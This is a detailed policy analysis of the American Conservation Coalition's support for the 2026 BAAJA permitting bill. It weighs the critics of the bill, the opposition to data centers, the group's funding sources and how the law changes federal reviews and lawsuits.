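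The weak point in the group's case is that companies building data centers compete on speed. A company that expects large profits from AI may take whatever power is available soonest, even if it would prefer a cleaner source and could afford one. Faster permits for clean projects would reduce that problem, but they wouldn't give the company a reason to wait.

### The bill's other supporters

BAAJA had backers who, like ACC, wanted to build faster, but not always for the same reasons. *Permitting Bill Clears Congress Amid Deep Divisions* (Gearino and Lavelle, 2026) reports that clean energy and fossil fuel advocates found common ground in the bill.

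ACC's closest allies are other conservative environmental groups, sometimes called the "eco-right". Nick Loris of C3 Solutions, the group behind C3 News Magazine, told Heatmap that this movement saw data centers and rising demand as a "tremendous and very real opportunity" for permitting reform. He wanted rules that would help power plants, transmission lines and pipelines serve the whole economy. AI made these changes more urgent for people who already wanted them.

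In July 2025, the Trump administration's Interior Department introduced extra reviews for wind and solar projects. The American Clean Power Association, which represents clean power companies, objected in *ACP Statement on Lengthy New Review Procedures from DOI for Energy Projects* (2025) that the policy added three layers of "needless process and unprecedented political review". It said the policy contradicted the administration's promises to lower energy prices and compete with China on AI.

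Political uncertainty was already affecting investment. In the American Clean Power Association's *American Energy, American AI*, an executive said his company had been investing about $3 billion a year in the United States but had slowed down because of unclear policy and tariffs. ACC complained mainly about long reviews and lawsuits, but wind and solar developers also needed protection from officials who might use the permitting process against them, since a deadline is of limited help if the government can refuse the permit.

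Labor unions probably had the most practical reason to support the bill, which was construction work. Union electricians can earn a living working on solar farms, gas plants or data centers, so unions don't have to share ACC's theory of conservation or its preference for voluntary standards. They care about how much gets built and whether their members get the work.

Some climate advocates supported easier permitting because they think the country must build much more to cut emissions. In 2023, according to Heatmap, the researcher Joshua Lappen called them "green growthers" and warned that permitting could split them and the clean energy industry from the rest of the environmental movement. Today many would belong to the "Abundance" movement, which wants government to remove obstacles to housing, energy and other things people need. They agree with ACC that delays do harm, but tend to be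 more comfortable with an active government.

The bill's four Senate sponsors needed terms that enough members of both parties could accept. Heatmap pointed out that many of the bill's policies were longstanding Republican priorities. It also credited senators with an economic policy that made the country more competitive without making the president more popular, which helps to explain how Democrats could vote for it.

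The supporters also had more than data centers in mind. According to Heatmap, the bill would make it easier to build transmission lines, pipelines and public transit, but opponents had "fixated" on data centers. Heatmap cited a leaked transcript showing that the opponents had planned this message within hours of the bill's release.

Supporters responded that the bill penalizes data centers and would force them to protect other Americans from higher electricity bills, Heatmap reported. Many Democrats had just won election on promises of such protection. Unlike ACC's advice to developers, this argument relies on a legal obligation. ACC Action still campaigned for the bill, so it was evidently willing to accept some new rules as part of a deal, despite its preference for voluntary measures.

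## The case against the group's position

The promise that BAAJA would make data centers cover their own costs did not persuade much of the environmental movement. On 13 October 2026, two weeks after senators introduced the bill, 185 organizations wrote to the Democratic leaders in Congress, Chuck Schumer and Hakeem Jeffries, to oppose what they called a "massive power grab by Big Tech and the fossil fuel industry". Landowners and rural conservatives also objected to the bill and to data centers, mostly for reasons that had little to do with climate. DeSmog's narrower criticism concerned ACC's part in the campaign.

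### Environmental groups and tribes

The New York Public Interest Research Group's *Oppose the Permitting Reform Data Center Power Grab* (2026) contains the full letter. Its 185 signatories included Greenpeace USA, National Nurses United and the Consumer Federation of America. That total is a loose measure of support, since the list also includes a private firm and an entry for "Concerned Citizen".

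ACC and the signatories disagree most about who gains when permits get faster for everyone. ACC expects large gains for clean projects because so many of them are stuck, while the signatories expect data centers and gas plants to gain most. Utilities have strong financial reasons to serve customers as large as data centers quickly, and they can build gas plants fast. According to the letter, gas generation under development for data centers has risen from roughly 4 gigawatts in early 2024 to more than 189. If the signatories are right, a law that treats all energy sources alike will still mostly help gas.

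They also value the permitting process even when it doesn't stop a project. Developers often use non-disclosure agreements to keep their plans secret, so a federal review may be how residents first learn what a project will do to their air and water. A review can inform neighbors or lead a developer to change the design even if nobody wins a lawsuit, which is a good answer to ACC's point that agencies win about 80 percent of appeals. The signatories added that Black, Brown and Indigenous communities, which already have a disproportionate share of polluting industry, have the most to lose from weaker reviews. They also objected that states and tribes would lose some of their power under the Clean Water Act to refuse harmful projects.

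Another dispute is over how hard it should be for the government to take back a permit. Wind and solar companies wanted protection because the Trump administration was holding up their projects. The signatories feared that the same protection would stop a later administration from slowing down gas plants and pipelines. Both concerns are reasonable, and which matters more depends on who holds most of the permits when the next administration takes office.

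The letter cites an estimate by researchers at UC Riverside and Caltech that air pollution from AI computing could cause more than 1,500 premature deaths a year in the United States by 2030. It also attributes 107,000 premature deaths and $820 billion in costs each year to fossil fuel plants. Both figures are probably far too high for power plants alone and appear to cover all fossil fuel burning, including in cars and trucks.

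The signatories overstated the bill's reach when they wrote that it would make it "virtually impossible to stop data centers". Counties keep their zoning powers, and many data centers need no federal permit. Communities could still sue over federal permits, though they would have only 150 days to do so, according to *185 Groups Slam Permitting Bill’s Sweetheart Deal for Data Centers* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, one of the signatories.

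Will Lawrence, a co-founder of the youth climate group Sunrise Movement, won a US House seat in Michigan that November. Johnson (2026) reported in *Incoming Congressman* that Lawrence granted that the bill had good provisions, but said data centers were "poisoning the entire conversation around the energy transition" in his district. People there saw new transmission lines as a way to feed data centers, and had turned against both the lines and clean energy. ACC hopes that demand from data centers will help get clean power built. If Lawrence is right, the association with data centers could instead reduce the local support that clean power needs.

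Tribal leaders said the bill would weaken the requirement to consult tribes about projects that affect sacred sites, according to a Native News Online report quoted in *Senate Approves Permitting Reform Bill, Heads to House for Debate* (Heidelberger, 2026). Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat who supports permitting reform in general, voted no for this reason. She said there was "no reason to threaten Tribal sovereignty" to lower energy costs and build clean power, according to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). Senators could have met her objection by dropping the changes to the National Historic Preservation Act while keeping faster permits for power lines.

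Other groups focused on data centers on public land. On the eve of the Senate vote, a coalition of more than 100 conservation groups demanded a halt to them, according to Common Dreams' *Coalition of 115 Groups Calls for Immediate Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The Wilderness Society, a land conservation group, had also backed a data center moratorium, as the title of Heatmap's *Why the Wilderness Society Backs a Data Center Moratorium* (2026) indicates. ACC, by contrast, prefers to steer developers toward better sites.

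### The charge that ACC gives industry cover

Green placed ACC in a "trifecta of overlapping special interest groups" with AI companies and fossil fuel giants. The criticism is that a conservation group's name is valuable to companies that want to build. Lawmakers expect a gas producer to ask for faster permits, so they give its arguments less weight. When a conservation group asks for the same thing, they may conclude that the environmental harm is acceptable. If they don't know that companies with a stake in the outcome helped fund the group's work, they will be partly misled, even if everyone at ACC believes in permitting reform.

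ACC's standing among Republicans makes it the group a company would most like to have on its side. In praise of the group, Matthew Burgess, an environmental economist at the University of Wyoming, told Grist that it was "probably easily the single most important advocacy group" behind whatever movement the party had made on climate.

Critics can also point out that ACC's advice to developers is voluntary, while the law it lobbied for helps developers whether or not they follow that advice.

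ACC could have given only limited cover, though. It has always described itself as conservative, and people following the debate would hardly have thought it spoke for environmentalists in general. Edwards reported that the Sierra Club and the National Wildlife Federation both opposed the bill. The federation's head, Collin O'Mara, is listed as a director of ACC Action, so the lobbying group had at least one director whose own organization opposed the bill. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that ACC Action is simply an industry front, although it reveals little about how much influence O'Mara had there.

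### Landowners and rural conservatives

Two Republican senators voted against BAAJA, and only Josh Hawley of Missouri gave data centers as the reason. He complained on X of "giveaways to data centers and industry" that would hurt farmers, according to *BAAJA Break* (Allen, 2026), a column critical of the bill. Allen also counted 11 House Republicans who voted no.

Mike Rounds of South Dakota objected to the bill's rules for power lines. He said his state's utilities commission had always settled most disputes between landowners and developers in a reasonable time. Under the bill, FERC would take over contested cases after 12 months, which he said would give "a weighted advantage to the developer". Rounds was the only Republican to vote no when the Senate first voted to advance the bill on 9 November, according to Northern Plains News' *Rounds casts only Republican vote against advancing permitting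 reform bill* (2026). Hawley also voted no in the later votes.

South Dakotans had recently been through a similar fight over a company's plan for a carbon dioxide pipeline. After years of controversy, the state in 2025 banned developers from using eminent domain, the power to take land from unwilling owners, for carbon pipelines. Frank Kloucek, a farmer and Democratic candidate for the utilities commission, warned that BAAJA would weaken landowners' rights and let energy developers who won certain lawsuits collect large awards from taxpayers, according to Heidelberger (2026), in *Kloucek Warns Senate Permitting Reform Bill Threatens SD Rights; Nelson Kinda Agrees*. The American Farm Bureau Federation, the country's largest farm organization, also wanted changes. Its *Senate Permitting Bill Needs Additional Protections for Agriculture* called for reform that reduced delays but respected state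 and local decisions.

These objections are awkward for ACC because they rest on property rights and localism, and its support for federal approval of power lines is already in tension with both principles.

In Texas, the argument was more about data centers themselves. At a Republican precinct meeting in Falls County in late March 2026, Rena Schroeder proposed that the state party call for a ban on them. Schroeder, who had voted Republican since Ronald Reagan, lives near a large OpenAI data center that was then under construction. By her account, others at the meeting started yelling and told her to ask for regulations instead. She announced that she was leaving the party, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). She was already an activist who had run for the state Senate, so she may not be typical, but even the people who yelled at her were apparently willing to ask for regulation.

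The Tribune found at least 82 data centers planned or under construction in state House districts that voted for Trump and elected a Republican representative in 2024. That was nearly 60 percent of the Texas total. Wes Virdell, a very conservative state representative, said his constituents feared new high-voltage lines would "destroy the Hill Country". Paul Bettencourt, a Republican state senator from Houston, thought opponents were short-sighted. He didn't want every county setting its own rules, because "stuff would never get built". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a Leon County resident asked commissioners to consider the long-term cost to taxpayers, the safety risks and the loss of "what makes this place home".

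Texas also shows a weakness in ACC's preference for markets and local decisions. A neighbor who has no say in a land sale can normally turn to the zoning board, but Texas counties generally have no power to zone. Matt Sebesta, the Republican who heads Brazoria County's government, told a room of angry residents that the county could deny a data center a tax break but do almost nothing else to stop it. He wanted the legislature to give counties more authority. BAAJA would not have changed what counties can do, so a rural Texan could reasonably oppose the local data center and have no strong view of the federal bill.

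### Polls and blocked projects

Teirstein and Yoder's *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* cites Gallup figures showing that about 70 percent of Americans oppose building AI data centers in their area, including 75 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans. The Tribune cited a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 65 percent opposed an AI data center in their community. Neither article gives the sample size, but a typical national sample of about 1,000 has a margin of error of around 3 points, which would still leave a majority opposed in both polls.

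The wording matters more, because both polls asked about building nearby, and people often oppose nearby projects, such as prisons or landfills, that they would accept elsewhere. The results therefore don't show how many Americans think the country should build fewer data centers, or what they thought of BAAJA. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites a Bowling Green State University poll with a question closer to policy. In that October 2026 poll, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data center construction.

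Teirstein and Yoder also reported survey data in which 53 percent of conservative Republicans opposed a local data center, compared with 44 percent of moderate Republicans. Both figures are lower than Gallup's 63 percent for all Republicans, so they probably come from a different survey or question. If the pattern is real, it is a problem for ACC, whose natural audience is conservatives who care about the land around them.

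Opposition to data centers stalled or blocked at least 75 projects worth roughly $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Teirstein and Yoder. They don't name the source of the count, but it is probably Data Center Watch, a project of the AI firm 10a Labs that tracks local disputes. Power the Future, an advocacy group that supports data centers, put the figure at $98 billion for the second quarter of 2025.

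These totals combine delays with cancellations. A company may still build a stalled project or move a blocked one to another county, and some announced projects would have failed without any protests. More than 800 groups in 49 states were opposing some 1,500 planned data centers, and 75 projects would be about one in twenty of those. That is a serious problem for the industry but hasn't ended the boom. Teirstein and Yoder reported that four technology companies expected to spend $670 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026.

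### The November 2026 elections

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers. Trapnell reported that they chose restrictions or bans in all but one. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, a limit that would keep out large AI campuses but allow smaller facilities. Five other Ohio communities, including Piqua and Urbana, approved outright bans.

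The results were so lopsided that Mansoor (2026), in the left-wing Intercept, and Betz (2026), at Fox Business, drew much the same conclusion from them. But the votes are a poor sample of the country because such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already strong. Some of the measures in Illinois were also only advisory.

Green went further and wrote that a "green wave against data centers" had helped flip several key races. Her best example would be Michigan's 7th District, where Lawrence defeated the Republican incumbent, Tom Barrett. Opposition to data centers became Lawrence's top issue, and he supports a federal moratorium on building them. But Barrett had won the district by less than four points in 2024, so a good year for Democrats might have been enough to unseat him.

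The same problem arises in Ohio and Texas. Sherrod Brown called his opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and beat him. But Brown had also represented Ohio in the Senate for three terms and had lost narrowly in 2024, a much better year for Republicans. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that Texas Democrats won the races for senator, governor and agriculture commissioner, and that candidates all the way down the ballot ran on data centers. Ruddock works for Free Press Action, which signed the October letter. Victories that broad suggest the swing had several causes, and high energy prices during the Iran war were an obvious one.

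None of these accounts compares the swing in places with a disputed data center project to the swing in similar places without one, so they can't separate the effect of data centers from other causes. Green's claim is plausible, especially for Lawrence's district, but the evidence doesn't show that any particular seat would have stayed Republican if data centers had not been an issue.

The elections strengthen the objection to passing BAAJA in the lame-duck session. Three weeks before the vote, the climate writer Bill McKibben said it would be "highly ironic" for Congress to respond to such an election by making data centers easier to build. Husted voted to advance the bill on 16 November, 13 days after losing his seat, according to the vote list published by No Dirty Data Center Deal.

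### Claims of outside funding

Some supporters of data centers say the opposition is less local than it looks. Fox News reported that Power the Future asked Representative James Comer and Senator Rand Paul, both Kentucky Republicans, to investigate what Power the Future called a "coordinated, billionaire-funded, and potentially foreign-backed political campaign". Power the Future named the Sierra Club, Food and Water Watch, Earthjustice and several other groups.

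The main financial evidence is weak. Grant records show that the New Venture Fund, the Sierra Club Foundation and the Sixteen Thirty Fund together received more than $13 million from donors who support environmental causes. All three pay for work on many issues, and the New Venture Fund alone has handled hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Fox News noted that it was unclear whether the donors meant the money for campaigns against data centers. DeSmog's evidence on ACC has the same weakness, because a gift to an organization doesn't show what the donor wanted done with it.

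Power the Future also counted 188 local opposition groups in 24 states, but that count does not show who funds them. Power the Future's founder, Daniel Turner, conceded that there was "certainly a lot for communities to discuss around data centers".

There is better evidence that national groups have organized around the issue. Environmental groups had found a new cause and a fundraising pitch in it, according to Colman (2026), in *‘A better way to be relevant’*. Food and Water Watch campaigned for a data center moratorium in New York. Axios' *Climate group presses Dems to seize on data center backlash* (2026) reported that Climate Power, a group that backs Democrats, advised the party in August 2026 on how to use the backlash. But Climate Power wrote in its memo that public opinion was already "cratering", and eight months earlier Roytburg (2025), in *A grassroots NIMBY revolt*, had described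 voters in Republican strongholds turning against data centers. National groups seem to have joined and amplified a movement that had started without them.

The industry organizes too. The Tribune reported that an aide to Texas Governor Greg Abbott warned data center representatives that they would lose political support unless they improved their public messaging. Within weeks, Texas Connects, a new nonprofit set up by the trade group Data Center Coalition, was running advertisements about jobs and tax revenue.

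## Whether the funding explains the group's position

Green reported that ACC had money from companies that would gain from more data centers. A reader could easily conclude that ACC supports data centers because of that money, but this conclusion combines three claims that need different evidence:

- Companies fund ACC. A tax filing or a statement from either side would establish this, preferably with an amount and a date.
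- ACC takes positions that suit those companies. Anyone can check this by comparing ACC's publications with what the companies want.
- ACC takes those positions because of the money. This needs some sign that ACC would have said something different without it.

Public records show some gas industry funding, though they don't confirm the gifts from Amazon, Anthropic, ExxonMobil and Continental Resources. ACC's support for faster permits and more data centers suits all four companies, while its defense of clean energy tax credits was much less useful to a gas producer. There is no public evidence that ACC would have taken a different view without the money, and it seems to have held its views on permitting and nuclear power before receiving it.

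### Donors who wanted action on climate change

Many of ACC's donors on public record are foundations that want Republicans to do more about climate change. The Hewlett Foundation's grant record, *American Conservation Coalition*, shows $100,000 in October 2018 for a campus program supporting clean energy "in a free-market economic setting". The foundation gave another $200,000 in March 2021. The Rockefeller Foundation's *American Conservation Coalition* shows $215,000 at the end of 2023 to bring young leaders from across the political spectrum together on climate policy. The Mott Foundation gave $110,000 in 2024 and $250,000 in 2025. The five grants total $875,000.

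Grantable's *American Conservation Coalition Inc*, a database page compiled from tax filings, lists more foundations of this kind, including Packard and the Aileen Getty Foundation. Aileen Getty, an heir to an oil fortune, also funds disruptive climate protests, so the source of a donor's wealth can be a poor guide to what the donor wants. The largest gift on the page for 2024 may be $900,000 from a donor called LL Green From Garbage, which would be about 18 percent of ACC's revenue that year. The gift's only stated purpose is "Environment".

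The same page lists $50,000 in 2024 from "American Exploration and Production", probably the American Exploration and Production Council, a trade group for oil and gas producers. If so, the gas industry was funding ACC at least a year before the first of the energy events Green described.

Liberal donors supported conservative climate groups because they thought climate policy would last only if both parties supported it. The Daily Climate's *Who funds conservative climate groups*, a summary of an E&E News investigation, reports that funders such as the MacArthur Foundation and Bill Gates's Breakthrough Energy gave to both liberal and conservative groups for this reason.

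ACC moved toward "energy dominance" while some of these donors were still funding it, so it was not simply repeating their views. The Mott Foundation's grant descriptions show the change. For the 2024 grant, Mott's *General Purposes* described ACC as a voice for conservatives "who want their leaders to address the climate crisis". A year later, Mott wrote that ACC was founded to build "the conservative environmental movement", and that sentence no longer mentioned the climate crisis. Mott still more than doubled its grant, although the new one covered two years instead of one.

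### ACC's positions and the dates of the gifts

Donors and the groups they fund can come to agree through selection, where donors look for groups that already agree with them and pay them to do more, or through influence, where a group changes what it says to win or keep a donor's money. If ACC held a view before a company first gave, selection more likely explains why the two agree. If ACC changed its view afterward, influence may explain the change, but so may something else.

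Dates aren't a perfect test, because a group may adopt a position before it receives any money, in the hope of a gift. A donor can also influence which of its existing views a group emphasizes without changing any of them.

| Date | ACC's position or activity | Dated funding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | Clean energy through innovation and free markets; neutral on a carbon tax | Hewlett, $100,000 |
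| 2021 | Market-based climate policy and limited government | Hewlett, $200,000 |
| 2024 | ACC Action lobbies for a nuclear licensing bill and promotes permitting reform | Mott, $110,000; Packard, $100,000; Arnold foundation, $50,000; American Exploration and Production, $50,000 |
| January 2025 | Top priorities are nuclear power, permitting and outproducing China in all energy, including oil and gas | None known |
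| April–May 2025 | Announces tour with the Hamm Institute; recommends ways to power AI, with faster permits for every source | Mott, $250,000, from March |
| April 2026 | Tour stop at Ohio State | Ascent Resources, amount unknown |
| June–September 2026 | Report on data centers' environmental impacts; rural siting proposal | None known |
| October 2026 | ACC Action campaigns for BAAJA | None known |

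No public record gives the date of the first gift from any of the four companies Green named. The comparison can therefore show how old each position is, but not whether ACC changed a position after Amazon or Anthropic began giving.

ACC's positions on nuclear power and permitting go back to at least 2024, before the activities Green described. They also follow from the preference for markets and limited government that ACC has had since it began. For both positions, the better explanation is that the companies funded ACC because it already held them, unless the companies' gifts turn out to be older than anyone has reported.

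The case that funding influenced ACC is stronger for gas. ACC's early work was about clean energy, but by January 2025 it also wanted the country to beat China at producing oil and gas. The trade group's gift came in 2024, before Grist reported that priority. But Trump won the presidency in November 2024 after promising more drilling, and ACC depends on its standing with Republicans. That gave it a strong reason to talk more about gas, probably a stronger one than a gift worth about 1 percent of its revenue.

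ACC also worked with companies that compete with gas. In May 2025, it signed a letter supporting Trump's nominee to lead ARPA-E, the federal agency that funds early-stage energy technology (American Conservation Coalition, 2025). The other signatories included the geothermal company Fervo and Antora Energy, which makes batteries that store heat.

Data centers are the hardest case because ACC's support is recent, as Green reported, and the AI companies' gifts may be recent too. But few environmental groups had any position on AI data centers before 2023, so it means little that ACC didn't have one. Other groups took up the subject at about the same time. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Letter of Support for Permitting Reform* (September 2025) announced that one of the foundation's staff had joined a coalition letter to congressional leaders, which cited AI as a reason to build power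 plants, transmission lines and pipelines faster. ACC could have reached its position by following the same debate, even without the gifts.

The coalition's preference for voluntary measures is easier to explain without its funding, because the group had already favored them for farm conservation, in which AI companies had little stake.

Influence is harder to rule out in 2025, when ACC's revenue rose by about $2.35 million and Mott's new grant accounted for only a small part of the increase. If AI companies supplied much of the rest, ACC would have risked a lot of funding by criticizing them. The influence explanation would be much weaker if the money came from climate foundations, whose 2025 filings should eventually show how much they contributed.

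Influence is easier to establish when someone pays for a particular message. Heatmap's *How Social Media Became a Permitting Reform Battleground* (2026) reported that social media influencers were getting thousands of dollars to post about BAAJA. Nobody has published comparable evidence about ACC, such as a grant agreement that required work on data centers or emails in which a donor asked for changes to a report.

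### Research on corporate giving

Economists have found signs that companies use charitable gifts for political purposes. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) is the most relevant study and covers US federal rulemaking from 2003 to 2016. When a federal agency proposes a rule, companies and nonprofits can submit written comments. The researchers matched these comments to tax forms on which large companies' charitable foundations list every grant.

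They found that a nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as a company shortly after the company's foundation gave to it. The nonprofit's comments were also worded more like the company's than other nonprofits' comments were. When a company's recent grantees commented alongside it, the agency's discussion of the final rule was more like the company's own comments.

Bertrand and colleagues checked whether companies and nonprofits were using the same terms to argue opposite sides, and found that this didn't account for the similar wording. They concluded that companies use grants strategically to get favorable comments from nonprofits. They warn that officials may treat a company and a nonprofit as independent sources when the company funds the nonprofit. Green makes a similar criticism of ACC.

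*Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimates that 6.3 percent of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. That would be 2.5 times what the companies' political action committees gave in a year, and 35 percent of what the companies spent on federal lobbying. In one test, when a member of Congress joined a committee that mattered to a company, the company's foundation gave more to charities in that member's district, much as corporate political action committees gave more to the member.

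The 6.3 percent figure is an average over all kinds of charity, including museums and food banks. The chance that a gift to ACC was political must be much higher, because ACC lobbies on energy. But a donor's motive doesn't show how the gift affected the recipient. A company can give for entirely political reasons to a group that already agrees with it and won't change its position.

The averages in *Hall of Mirrors* can't show whether funding explains ACC's position. An average increase in agreement could come from a minority of nonprofits that changed a lot while the rest didn't change, and the study doesn't show which kind ACC would be. The study covers comments on agency rules and grants from corporate foundations, whereas much of ACC's work was on legislation and its gifts may have come directly from the companies. Still, the findings are a reason to take Green's suspicion seriously and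 ask for the dates and terms of the gifts.

The timing in the study could also arise because companies give to nonprofits that already agree with them. A company may give just before a rule it cares about, so that the nonprofit can afford to comment. The money then affects how much the nonprofit says more than what it believes. Something similar seems most likely at ACC, whose revenue more than tripled between 2022 and 2025. Donors paid for staff, events and reports that a smaller group couldn't have afforded, even if ACC's leaders would have supported faster permits anyway.

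### John Arnold's money

Other supporters of BAAJA also faced questions about their funding. Emily Atkin's climate newsletter HEATED investigated John Arnold, a Houston billionaire, in the article *The gas billionaire fueling BAAJA*. A researcher at the watchdog group Revolving Door Project shared the article's main findings on 1 December, the day the House passed the bill (Brown, 2026). HEATED found that Arnold had given millions of dollars to organizations that supported BAAJA, including environmental groups and think tanks. His private investment firm had also backed several companies that could profit from some of the bill's provisions. One of the companies sells technology that the bill would require some utilities to install.

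ACC also received $50,000 from the Laura and John Arnold Foundation in 2024, according to Grantable, or about 1 percent of its revenue that year. A gift of that size may have helped with the group's work on permitting, but it is unlikely to have decided the group's position.

Arnold made his fortune trading natural gas, first at Enron and then at his own hedge fund. He now chairs Grid United, which develops long-distance power lines, and has invested in Fervo, according to *The Big Interview*, an episode of the podcast Shift Key. Grid United could benefit from the law, since *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill* (St. John, 2026) ranks transmission first among its beneficiaries. Arnold therefore has a conflict of interest, though "gas billionaire" describes his past better than it describes these investments.

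His philanthropy, Arnold Ventures, had explained its support for permitting reform well before BAAJA. In its *America Needs Bipartisan Energy Permitting Reform Now* (2024), president Kelli Rhee said she was "profoundly disappointed" that Congress had left a permitting deal out of a spending bill, and argued that the country needed more energy infrastructure as demand grew. Its November 2025 paper, *Energy Infrastructure for the Future*, listed nuclear, geothermal and renewable energy, transmission and critical minerals as things to build, citing lower costs, lower emissions and a more reliable grid. This is a coherent case for the policy, but it doesn't answer HEATED's complaint about disclosure, because Arnold could sincerely favor a law and also make money from it.

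Conservative critics accuse Arnold of nearly the opposite. In *Meet the former oil trader smuggling the green agenda*, an article for the right-wing outlet Blaze Media, Roberts (2026) wrote that Arnold backs "nominally" conservative energy groups that favor green energy and are hostile to fossil fuels. The conservative Capital Research Center counts $2.7 million in gifts from the Arnolds to the Environmental Defense Fund and its lobbying arm since 2019, and almost $2.5 million to the Clean Air Task Force, which works to cut carbon emissions. HEATED's readers could see Arnold's gifts as gas money promoting an industry bill, while Blaze's readers could see them as climate money corrupting Republicans, and a list of gifts can't show which view is right.

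### Other supporters of faster permits

Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, has much closer ties to its funder than ACC has to any known donor. Charles Koch created it and his network finances it. His company, Koch, Inc., owns refineries and pipelines and has started building data centers. In 2025 the group asked the Trump administration to "clear the red tape" that kept energy companies from powering AI, according to DeSmog's *The Koch Network Is Pushing Trump to Accelerate AI, Documents Show*. Koch could hardly have chosen to fund the group because it already agreed with him, since he founded it. But he has opposed regulation for decades, so it is still hard to separate his beliefs from his business interests.

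The two groups also disagreed about subsidies. Americans for Prosperity ran a $20 million campaign for the 2025 tax law that cut clean energy credits, while ACC defended those credits. ACC therefore did not take the gas companies' side on every issue.

The Foundation for American Innovation, which co-hosts ACC's energy summit, has donors with very different aims. DeSmog reported that its supporters include Stand Together Trust, part of Koch's network. It has also received a grant from Giving Green, which directs donations to climate charities. In *Foundation for American Innovation* (2026), Giving Green says it expects the think tank to "play an important role in supporting permitting reform for clean energy". A libertarian funder and a climate funder can both pay for the same work on permits for different reasons.

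Some people who praised parts of BAAJA are hard to connect to industry money. David Pomerantz, who runs a watchdog group that criticizes utilities and fossil fuel companies, discussed the bill's best provisions on a podcast, Heatmap's *How the Permitting Reform Bill's Best Stuff Works* (2026). Lala (2026) called the bill's grid provisions ambitious in *The bipartisan permitting bill gets transmission right*, written for the Center for Public Enterprise. That think tank promotes public investment, and its politics have little in common with ACC's. St. John reports that even environmental groups that fought the bill said its transmission reforms were vital to the country's climate goals.

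An environmental group can want faster approval of power lines without any money from AI or gas companies. That explains much of what ACC wanted from BAAJA, but not its promotion of data centers. The AI companies' gifts could still have influenced that promotion, and the dates of those gifts would be the most useful thing for ACC to publish.

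## How far the new law speeds data center approval

BAAJA speeds up federal approvals, so it does almost nothing directly for a data center that doesn't need one. It may still help the power lines, power plants and pipelines that serve that data center. The law matters most for data centers that are on federal land or depend on a new interstate gas pipeline.

Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) rejected both the claim by some supporters that the bill would not help data centers at all and the opposite claim that it was an unqualified gift to the industry.

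In early November, the bill's four sponsors proposed a substitute for the text they had introduced in September. The Senate passed a revised version, which became law. Some of the best-known criticisms date from October and describe provisions that the sponsors later softened.

### When a project needs a federal review

BAAJA adds to the list of things that do not count as a "major federal action" and so do not need a NEPA review. It also gives agencies more ways to avoid a detailed study, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026), a summary of the September bill by Congress's research agency:

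- An agency can combine two or more categorical exclusions to cover a single project, with some limits.
- It can rely on a state, tribal or other federal review that does the same job as a NEPA review.
- Once the lead agency decides what level of review a project needs, the other agencies must accept its decision.

Congress also wrote some new exclusions into the law. *BAAJA and NEPA* (Johansson, 2026) gives examples from another Congressional Research Service analysis, such as certain gas pipeline work, geothermal tests, and infrastructure repairs that cost less than $10 million. None of these is a data center, but a developer could still benefit if an agency used the more flexible rules to cover, say, a short access road across federal land.

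A developer that skips the NEPA review still needs a permit. Whether an agency can approve a project generally depends on separate laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)*. For example, a company that avoids an impact statement for a stream crossing still needs permission to cross the stream.

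When an agency carries out a review, it may now ignore scientific research that appears after it announces the review. Bookbinder (2026), a lawyer who opposes the law, objects in the memo *The Managers' Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* that this includes research the public submits before the comment deadline. The change prevents late research from restarting the review. But data centers are changing quickly, and an agency that announces a review in 2027 could approve a data center in 2029 without considering anything researchers learned about its pollution in between.

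### Deadlines for agencies

A 2023 law already gave agencies one year to complete a NEPA environmental assessment and two years for a full impact statement, according to BCSE, a clean energy business group. Impact statements were also getting faster before BAAJA. The median took 2.2 years in 2024, 28 percent less than in 2020.

BAAJA sets deadlines for more of the steps, including the permit decision, and lets the applicant sue to enforce them. The September bill also had penalties that Bookbinder (2026), in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, called "somewhat bizarre". If an agency missed a deadline, the senior career officials responsible would have to spend at least half of each workweek fixing the problem. The head of the agency could not travel more than 25 miles from the office on official business until the agency had finished.

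The substitute amendment keeps the travel ban. *Summary of Changes Contained in Substitute Amendment*, by the Democrats on the two Senate committees behind the bill (ENR and EPW), lists a clarification that the ban can apply to the head of the Army Corps of Engineers. Bookbinder questioned whether such penalties are constitutional.

Deadlines help most when an agency has let an application sit. They help less when the agency has too few biologists or engineers to do the work, since it may then meet the deadline by writing a less thorough study. BAAJA also reduces the risk that opponents will sue over such a study and get the permit canceled.

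### Limits on lawsuits

Opponents now have 150 days to challenge a NEPA review in court. NEPA itself had set no deadline, so the general six-year limit for suing the federal government applied (28 U.S.C. § 2401(a)). Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, incorrectly put the old limit at five years. Some projects already had less time, including large projects in the federal FAST-41 program, whose two-year limit BAAJA also shortens.

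Bookbinder did not consider cutting the deadline to sue from six years to five months a serious problem. Groups that have followed a review can decide quickly whether to sue, and they usually file early because they want to stop construction. The new deadline is harder on a resident who learns of a secretive project only after the agency has finished its work.

That resident would probably have lost the right to sue anyway. Under BAAJA, challengers must have commented during the review and can sue only over issues they raised in those comments. Previously, a group could usually sue over an issue that someone else had raised. The comment requirement does not apply to reviews whose comment periods took place before BAAJA became law.

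BAAJA also sends NEPA cases straight to a federal court of appeals, skipping the district court. Cases about projects under the Natural Gas Act or the Federal Power Act go to the appeals court in Washington, D.C. Other cases about a particular project go to the appeals court for the project's region.

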